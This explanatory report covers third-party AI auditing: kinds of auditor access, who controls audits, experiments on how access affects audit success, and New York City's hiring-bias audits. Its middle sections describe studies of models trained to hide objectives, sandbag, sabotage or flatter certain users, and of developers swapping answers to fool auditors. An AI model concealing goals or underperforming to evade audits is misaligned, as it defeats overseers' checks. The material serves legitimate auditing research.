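# Third-party AI auditing: how much auditors can see, and what would give them more power

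## What an auditor needs from the company being audited

In a third-party AI audit, people outside the company that develops an AI system examine the system or the company against a stated question or standard. Some auditors examine algorithms that already affect the public, such as software that ranks job applicants or recommender systems that pick what a social media user sees next. Others examine the most advanced general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the "frontier developers" that train them.

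Demand for outside audits comes largely from distrust of self-assessment. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained at a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Outside auditors have no product to launch, but they can't read files or question staff unless the company lets them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared thirteen audit schemes outside AI, including ones for nursing homes, children's toys and company accounts. All thirteen gave auditors some access to confidential material, which AI auditors mostly have to ask the company for.

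### Insiders, hired outsiders and uninvited ones

A company's own staff carry out internal review. They can see nearly everything, but their employer decides whether anyone else reads their findings. Some companies separate their internal audit department from the product teams, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, still consider such a department too dependent to give the public credible assurance. Raji and colleagues add that staff tend to test for what customers and regulators care about, so a firm that sells policing software puts the concerns of police departments ahead of those of the people in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

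In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm or non-profit, and a contract sets what the auditor will see and may publish. For frontier models, the two sides almost always negotiate these contracts case by case and keep the terms confidential, according to Brundage and colleagues.

University researchers, journalists, campaign groups and ordinary users also test products uninvited, choosing their own questions and publishing without the company's permission. They usually see only what any customer sees, and the terms of use may forbid the testing. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the resulting trade-off, in which insiders have privileged access but doubtful independence, outsiders may have to rely on public data, and hired auditors fall somewhere between.

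Most writers call internal review a "first-party" audit, but they disagree about the other labels for these arrangements. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls an audit "second-party" if a consultancy under contract to the developer carries it out, and counts only someone with no contract as a third party. Raji and colleagues use "third-party" for ostensibly independent auditors whom someone has engaged, and note that by convention the work of uninvited journalists and academics does not count as an audit. In its broad sense, "third-party" covers hired outsiders, uninvited outsiders and public inspectors, so readers can tell little about an auditor's independence from the label alone.

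### Audits and evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model does or can do. An audit may include evaluations, but the auditor also compares the results with a standard and reaches a conclusion that other people can act on. For example, an evaluation might show that a model can break into a simulated company network. An auditor would then ask whether the developer knew, whether its own safety policy required stronger safeguards at that level of skill, and whether the developer had them in place before release. Brundage and colleagues call much of this verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true.

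*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring an audit to have formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take their conditions from aerospace, where auditors are independent and external, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur. To find a fault that involves the whole aircraft, they test the whole aircraft. By the same reasoning, an auditor can learn little about a hospital application from good scores for the language model it is built on. Much of what is called AI auditing fails one or more of these conditions.

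An audit's result can depend on which standard the auditor applies. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in false positives, people the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both sides relied on the same data but disagreed about which standard the tool had to meet.

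### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into four kinds. One of the paper's examples, a chatbot that panders to its users' politics, helps show how they differ.

With **black-box access**, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to test, for example, whether a chatbot answers a question about taxes differently when the user has mentioned being a conservative. The auditor writes pairs of conversations that differ only in that detail and compares the replies.

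**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a pandering reply was, even if it never came up in the test. Black-box testers can only repeat the question many times and hope a rare answer appears.

**White-box access** lets the auditor inspect or alter the model's internals, including its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (measures of how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result). The auditor can use the activations to test whether the model registers a user's politics. If a classifier trained on them cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, Casper and colleagues argue, that is stronger evidence against this kind of pandering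 than any collection of even-handed replies. If the classifier can distinguish them, that does not prove pandering, because a model might register a user's politics without using them. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, which can reveal whether dangerous knowledge that the developer tried to suppress remains in the model.

**Outside-the-box access** covers information about the model: training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results and conversations with staff. It can show whether the company's own testers noticed the pandering before launch and what managers did about it, which nobody can learn from the weights.

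Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it, since an auditor might read every internal memo and never get to query the model. Authors also define the categories differently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it outside the box. The version of the model being tested matters as much as the kind of access. A tester who gets only refusals from the public product cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to use it, so evaluators ask for versions with few safeguards.

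Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence about the system at less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues hold that rigorous work also needs white-box and outside-the-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, object that this argument leaves out two other resources, the number of queries an auditor may send and the computing power available to analyse the answers. Experiments have begun to measure what each of these contributes. In practice, auditors further from the company tend to get less access. In a table by Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, regulators either white-box or grey-box, and outside researchers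 and users black-box.

### Where power lies in an audit

Access is only one of the things that somebody has to decide before an audit can find anything. Each of the cases in the following sections can be read against this list:

- Who chooses the auditor? A company with a free choice can shop for a lenient one. A regulator or an accrediting body could choose instead.
- Who pays? A fee that does not depend on the result is a start, but an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be kind. Working for nothing does not fully remove the pressure, because an evaluator who wants to test the next model needs the developer's goodwill.
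- Who sets the scope, meaning the questions, dates, systems and documents that the audit may cover? A narrow scope can leave the main risk unexamined. A vague one is little better. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with a question about whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination.
- What does the auditor see, and for how long? At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues report, outside evaluators of frontier models rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Developers sometimes updated a model in the middle of the testing, which invalidated earlier results.
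- Who may edit the report? Many companies want a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information before publication. Taking out a detail that would help someone build a weapon is one thing, and softening a conclusion is another. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors at set points and would keep its objections on record.
- Who sees the report? It may go to the public, to a regulator, to the company's board, or only to the managers who ordered it. A common compromise gives the public a redacted version.
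- What follows a bad finding? This is the auditor's leverage: what the auditor can do if the company refuses, delays, edits or ignores. The auditor might publish, withdraw, report to a regulator or trigger a penalty. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

These powers work together. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from the company examining itself when the company selects and pays the auditor, determines scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. The company cannot choose or pay uninvited testers or edit their work, but it does not have to show them anything.

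### The case for limits and the case for more

Companies have serious reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. A model's weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards, so a leak through an auditor could harm the public as well as the company. Training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry knowledge from one to another. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary queries to infer a model's hidden characteristics, extract pieces of its training data or train a rival model on its answers. Logs may contain private conversations that users never expected an auditor to read. Privacy law and export controls may also forbid the company to share some material.

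Another reason is that audits are expensive. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, noted that repeating a developer's tests takes a great deal of time and computing power, and that few people combine skill in testing models with knowledge of fields such as biosecurity. Its members' approach is to give assessors the minimum information necessary and to let developers decide when, and how deeply, to involve them. Where audits are voluntary, a company that chooses to be audited also bears an expense that its less careful competitors avoid.

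Legal exposure is a weaker reason than these to limit access. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also fear what deeper access would reveal, since evidence of poor risk management can damage a reputation or support a lawsuit. A company may fairly object to hasty or mistaken findings, but it has a much weaker case for avoiding accurate ones. Giving it a chance to correct errors before publication largely meets the fair objection.

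Auditors want more access because there is much they cannot establish from outside. A modern model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so passing black-box tests shows only that the testers did not find a failure. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When outsiders do find a fault, they often cannot tell whether it came from the data, the training method or a filter added later, which makes it hard to recommend a fix. They may not even be able to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. Casper and colleagues add that a poor audit can be worse than none, because a favourable report may lead people to trust the system more than they should.

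Part of this conflict comes from companies' fear of theft, which engineers have proposed to ease by letting an auditor examine a model without being able to copy it. That would not give a reluctant company a reason to grant access, so reformers have turned mostly to law to provide one.

### Three families of remedy

Access rights let an auditor, a researcher or a regulator see specified material without the company's consent. Mandated audits and disclosure require the company to be examined and to publish or file the results, and a mandate can also let someone other than the company choose or pay the auditor. One statute may contain both access rights and mandates. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) distinguishes the data access that the EU's Digital Services Act offers researchers from the external audits it requires of large platforms. Legal protection,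 which its advocates call a safe harbor, shields good-faith testers who follow stated rules from lawsuits, prosecution and account bans.

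## Experiments that vary how much an auditor can see

A law that gives auditors access to AI systems has to specify how much. Lawmakers long had little to go on except arguments about what an auditor could in principle do with a model's weights or a company's files. Since 2025, researchers have begun to test those arguments, mostly by planting faults in models and checking whether auditors with different kinds of access find them.

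### What deeper access makes possible

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access by listing techniques that black-box auditors cannot use. One is a guided search for inputs that make a system fail. With an image classifier, an auditor who has the gradients can calculate which small change to each pixel would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, while a black-box tester has to try changes and see what happens. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed slightly as a pixel can, so auditors of language models use gradients to choose which word swaps to try next.

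Some successful black-box attacks have depended on white-box access to a different model. Researchers used openly available models to compute several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then tried them on those closed models. Casper and colleagues concede that handwritten prompts and some automated black-box methods can compete with white-box attacks on language models. But black-box and white-box attacks tend to find different failures. Many black-box attacks read like ordinary sentences, while gradient-guided ones often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

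Fine-tuning can uncover suppressed abilities with little data. By 2024 several groups had shown that training on a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of a language model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune a model this way learns what it could do for someone who stole the weights, or for a customer if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

Reading a model's internals could also give auditors evidence that a fault is absent, which passing black-box tests cannot prove. Auditors who understood how a model computes its answers could predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody had tried. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had reached a thorough understanding only of networks performing simple tasks, and the paper calls doing so at scale an open challenge.

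Information about how a company built its model mainly helps an auditor decide where to look. If the company trained the model on judgments from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor has a reason to test for that group's biases. Internal test results show what the company has already tested. If the company says it has fixed a flaw, an auditor with the old and new weights can check how well the fix worked. Training data can also reveal problems directly. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

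All this shows that deeper access gives auditors more to work with. But Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not compare two auditors with different access on the same system, so a regulator can't learn from their paper how much worse the black-box auditor would do.

### What queries alone can establish

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more modest demand, with black-box access as the minimum. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, who wrote it, favour this minimum because it poses less risk to companies and makes audits more efficient and easier to standardise. An auditor can put the same questions to two companies' hiring tools even if the tools have nothing in common internally. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how often an audit needs more.

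One reason an audit might need more is that rare failures take a great many queries to find. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 requests, and the auditor's queries are a random sample of ordinary use. The chance that the auditor sees the failure at least once in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 queries, an auditor who sends 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 queries and reaches 95% with about 30,000. At the same failure rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day would give about a thousand dangerous answers a day. An auditor who sends 1,000 queries and sees nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true rate.

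The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises the failure and samples the right kind of request. If the chatbot fails only late in long conversations, one-line questions will miss the problem however many the auditor asks. An auditor who knows where to look, for example from gradients, logs or internal test results, can do much better than the formula suggests.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a known fault, and other people try to find the fault without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, or aiming for a high score in training by means other than doing the task well.

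Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. Access seems to have mattered. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. That fits the argument for deeper access, but one failed team is weak evidence. A more skilled team might have succeeded with queries alone, and nobody can repeat the experiment with the same people once they know the answer.

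To get around that problem, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post, replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh repeatedly. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internals) found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often stuck with an early guess, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. The interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the goal. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, and warns that the results may not reflect how they would perform elsewhere.

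*AuditBench* tested a much larger set of faults, and its results were less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

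With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its three best tools, all black-box, used a second model to write many varied prompts and raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on versions trained more strongly against confession. One white-box tool, designed to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. With this tool, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

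One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies.

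Despite these results, an auditor may still need the company's cooperation, because an ordinary customer using a normal chat window can't make a model write the user's lines or continue a piece of raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case a white-box tool picked up signs of competitive programming problems, which pointed towards the hidden behaviour (writing code that only appears to pass its tests), but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. None of the tools searched the training data, which had been very useful in Anthropic's game.

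Auditing is even harder when a model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. The auditors received five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three that were harmless. The opposing team had also given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to create false leads.

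In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They judged two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

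Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example of a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. But some harmless models improved as well, so Taylor and colleagues could not treat improvement as proof of concealment. Fine-tuning access would therefore help an auditor a lot in finding out whether a model has a dangerous skill, but much less in finding out whether the model had been hiding it. The game involved only one team of auditors, and it was deliberately difficult because the opposing team set out to defeat them.

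Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on models the company had trained to sabotage it but not to hide the sabotage. One person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models.

### Small models that auditors can map from outside

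Many audited systems are far simpler than chatbots, and queries alone may be nearly enough to audit them. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted an artificial relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk of death that rose once a certain laboratory value passed a threshold. The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

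When Astra read the weights without tools, it recovered the planted relationships in networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. Once it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did just as well when it could only query the network as when it could also see the weights.

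For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the same researchers trained eight models on real patient records from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. Astra audited each model three times using only queries, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies. Liu and Yang also let Astra see the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws, but this barely improved its description of what the networks computed.

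Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass. Still, Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, so a regulator would have many reports to sort through. The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a purpose-written script with no language model found all 24 planted flaws.

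These models took 25 inputs and returned a single number. An auditor can build a fairly complete picture of such a model by varying one input at a time and recording how the output changes. Nobody can do that with a chatbot, because its input can be any text. So a law might reasonably require less internal access to a hospital's risk score than to a frontier model, provided the auditor can send enough queries and has the computing power to use the answers.

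### How far queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure these trade-offs directly. In their November 2026 paper, they varied access, the number of queries and computing power together to see what each added. The auditor in their experiments is a probe, a small neural network that learns to turn information from a model into an audit result. Their procedure has seven steps, which their fairness experiment illustrates:

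1. Choose what to audit. Here it is the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as how far the auditor's estimate falls from the true gap on average.
3. Build a probe and train it on models whose true gap the researchers know.
4. List the resources an auditor might have and choose several amounts of each.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
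6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a clumsy design doesn't make a resource look useless.
7. Join up the combinations that give equally good audits, like contour lines on a map.

An auditor can trade queries for access if a contour line runs from many queries and little access to few queries and much access. Adding more of either resource doesn't help if it never moves the auditor to a better contour line.

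The researchers applied the procedure to three tasks. Neural networks compute in layers, and deeper access gave the probe more of these layers to work with, starting with the one nearest the output and moving back towards the input. The researchers measured computing power by the number of parameters (learned numbers) in the probe.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
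| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
| Least access | Prediction only | Prediction only | Text of the reply |
| Deeper access | Raw score, then hidden layers | Raw score, then hidden layers | Word probabilities, then hidden layers |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
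| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness.** More queries and more computing power helped the auditor more than deeper access did. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 means that the auditor misjudges the gap between the groups by ten percentage points. The result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor with only two queries for each group can't estimate those averages well, however much of the model's interior is visible. A company that wants to keep its internals private could reasonably offer more queries instead.

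**Manipulated answers.** The trade no longer works if the company might cheat. A company that can recognise the auditor's queries, perhaps by the account or the wording of a published test, can send them to a better-behaved model or replace bad answers with acceptable ones, while the public goes on using the ordinary system. Extra queries don't help, because they all get the same treatment. Auditors can make cheating harder by keeping their questions secret and testing through ordinary accounts. A language model may also behave differently when it shows signs of recognising a test, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

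Goyal and colleagues simulated a simple form of this cheating, in which the developer receives one input but reports the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite prediction. They scored the probe with AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

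With predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains input details that later layers lose, so the probe can detect when a swapped response doesn't match the query. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to hidden layers, and larger probes rarely helped.

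Together, those gains raise the average to only about 0.69, although that figure includes probes with very few queries. Deeper access made cheating detectable but far from obvious. A more determined developer might also fake the internal values, which would take more work because the values would have to be consistent across many layers.

Access to just one hidden layer made a probe much better at detecting lies by language models. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The first hidden layer raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one hidden layer. More data therefore made up for much of the missing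 access but, on average, not all of it. With 3,000 examples, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Using only the text of replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral, where extra data could also make up for the missing layers. A legal minimum for access based on tests of Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral with far too little information.

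Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should state how many queries and how much computing power an auditor gets, as well as what the auditor may see. That seems right for fairness audits, where a generous query allowance can provide most of what an auditor needs. The results on lies are harder to turn into a rule, because the probes worked less well on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, such as when a model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. On one kind, the results for two of the models were close to guessing. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original lies.

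The simulated audits were also easier than real ones in some ways. The researchers knew the right answers and could train their probes on thousands of labelled examples, whereas an auditor who suspects a company of swapping answers has no labelled examples of that company's past swaps. The classifiers had only five inputs and learned from synthetic data. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination, and an auditor would not know in advance which run was best. On the other hand, a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments did not vary access to weights, training data or internal documents, or let the auditor choose each question based on the previous answer.

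## New York City's hiring-software audits and who pays the auditor

Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment suggests that an auditor measuring a gap between two groups mainly needs many of the system's outputs. New York City has required audits of this kind since July 2023, when it became the first place in the world to make bias audits of commercial software compulsory. But the city gave auditors no right to the outputs, and it left employers to choose and pay the auditor and to decide whether they needed an audit at all.

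### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs that report to a New York office. The employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. An auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or the audit's outcome, but the employer may pay its fee.

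The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law does not make clear whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. Job seekers cannot sue under the law.

For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The main result is the impact ratio:

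impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate

If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but does not have to do so for age or disability.

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and may keep using the tool. However, anyone bringing a case under other discrimination laws could use that ratio as evidence.

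The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore buy the same software and have different duties, and nobody outside can check how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Civil-society groups asked the city to drop this test because they expected employers to declare themselves exempt. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reports that software vendors lobbied for narrow definitions and that the city kept the test.

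### How the choice of data changes the result

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same vendor's tool, as long as the employer that commissioned the audit contributes some of its own. In this invented example, one employer's poor result disappears into the pool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
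| Other employers | 450 of 900 | 432 of 900 | 0.96 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 462 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

Pooling has a legitimate purpose, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. But someone applying to this employer would see 0.92 and could not work out the 0.60. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website. They also found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

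The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose 15 of 1,000 applicants are Native American and the tool advances three of them, or 20%, against 50% for the most successful group. Their impact ratio is 0.40, but one more success would raise it to 0.53, so there is a fair statistical case for leaving out such an unstable number. As a result, Indigenous applicants learn almost nothing from the audits the law requires. Omitting a small group can also raise the other groups' ratios if the omitted group had the highest selection rate. For example, a group selected at 45% has a ratio of 0.75 when the highest rate is 60%, but 0.90 if the 60% group is left out and the next-highest rate is 50%.

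Many applicants never state their race or sex, and the calculation ignores them. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and all *x* applicants of unknown background belonged to that group too, its true selection rate would lie between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and the ratio from 0.67 to 1. Under the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known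 ones, the figure fell to 28%.

When an employer has too few records, the auditor may use "test data". One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results can't show how the tool treats real people.

### Few audits, and mostly flattering ones

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

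These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have ordered an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, because it came largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices sent to applicants later.

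Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began. Lawyers probably advised employers to risk a modest city fine rather than publish results that could lead to a federal discrimination case, though the researchers could not prove this from the reports alone.

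Gerchick and colleagues collected more reports over a longer period, ending in November 2024, and found 116 audits, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, because a single audit contains many ratios and one low figure is enough to put it in the 53%. The finding also shows that some employers publish unwelcome numbers. But the collection covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

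### Auditors who had to bargain for data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well. They had more trouble getting the records than doing the arithmetic. Most employers rent their hiring software, so the vendor often holds the data, and the law places no duty on the vendor. Some auditors couldn't get what they needed because of a confidentiality agreement between their client and the vendor. One described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* traces part of the problem to the city's rules, which don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring decision.

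The rules also gave little guidance on which records to use. One interviewee pointed out that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's data "that would give stellar results". Other interviewees described auditors guessing applicants' race and sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

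The auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some sold advice to the companies they audited, while others thought this disqualified them. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies whose accounts they check. A practical argument for letting auditors advise clients is that one auditor had to work closely with clients on their record-keeping before a decent audit was possible. A separate consultant could do that preparation, but it would cost the employer more. Some New York employers had another of their own departments do the audit and treated it as independent. Before the New York law took effect, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommended formal evaluation of algorithm auditors, and perhaps accreditation, but the city did not require a licence.

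### What the state found when it checked the city

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

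A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the Comptroller's figures. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17. It had received two complaints. A complaint-based system was likely to produce few complaints, because applicants who don't know about the software have no reason to complain about it.

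The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DLA Piper also warns of a stricter approach in 2026. Both firms sell services to employers worried about enforcement, and DCI carries out Local Law 144 audits, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than a record of fines would be. Even with better inspections, an employer could still argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters never gave the score enough weight.

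### Two audits that companies ordered voluntarily
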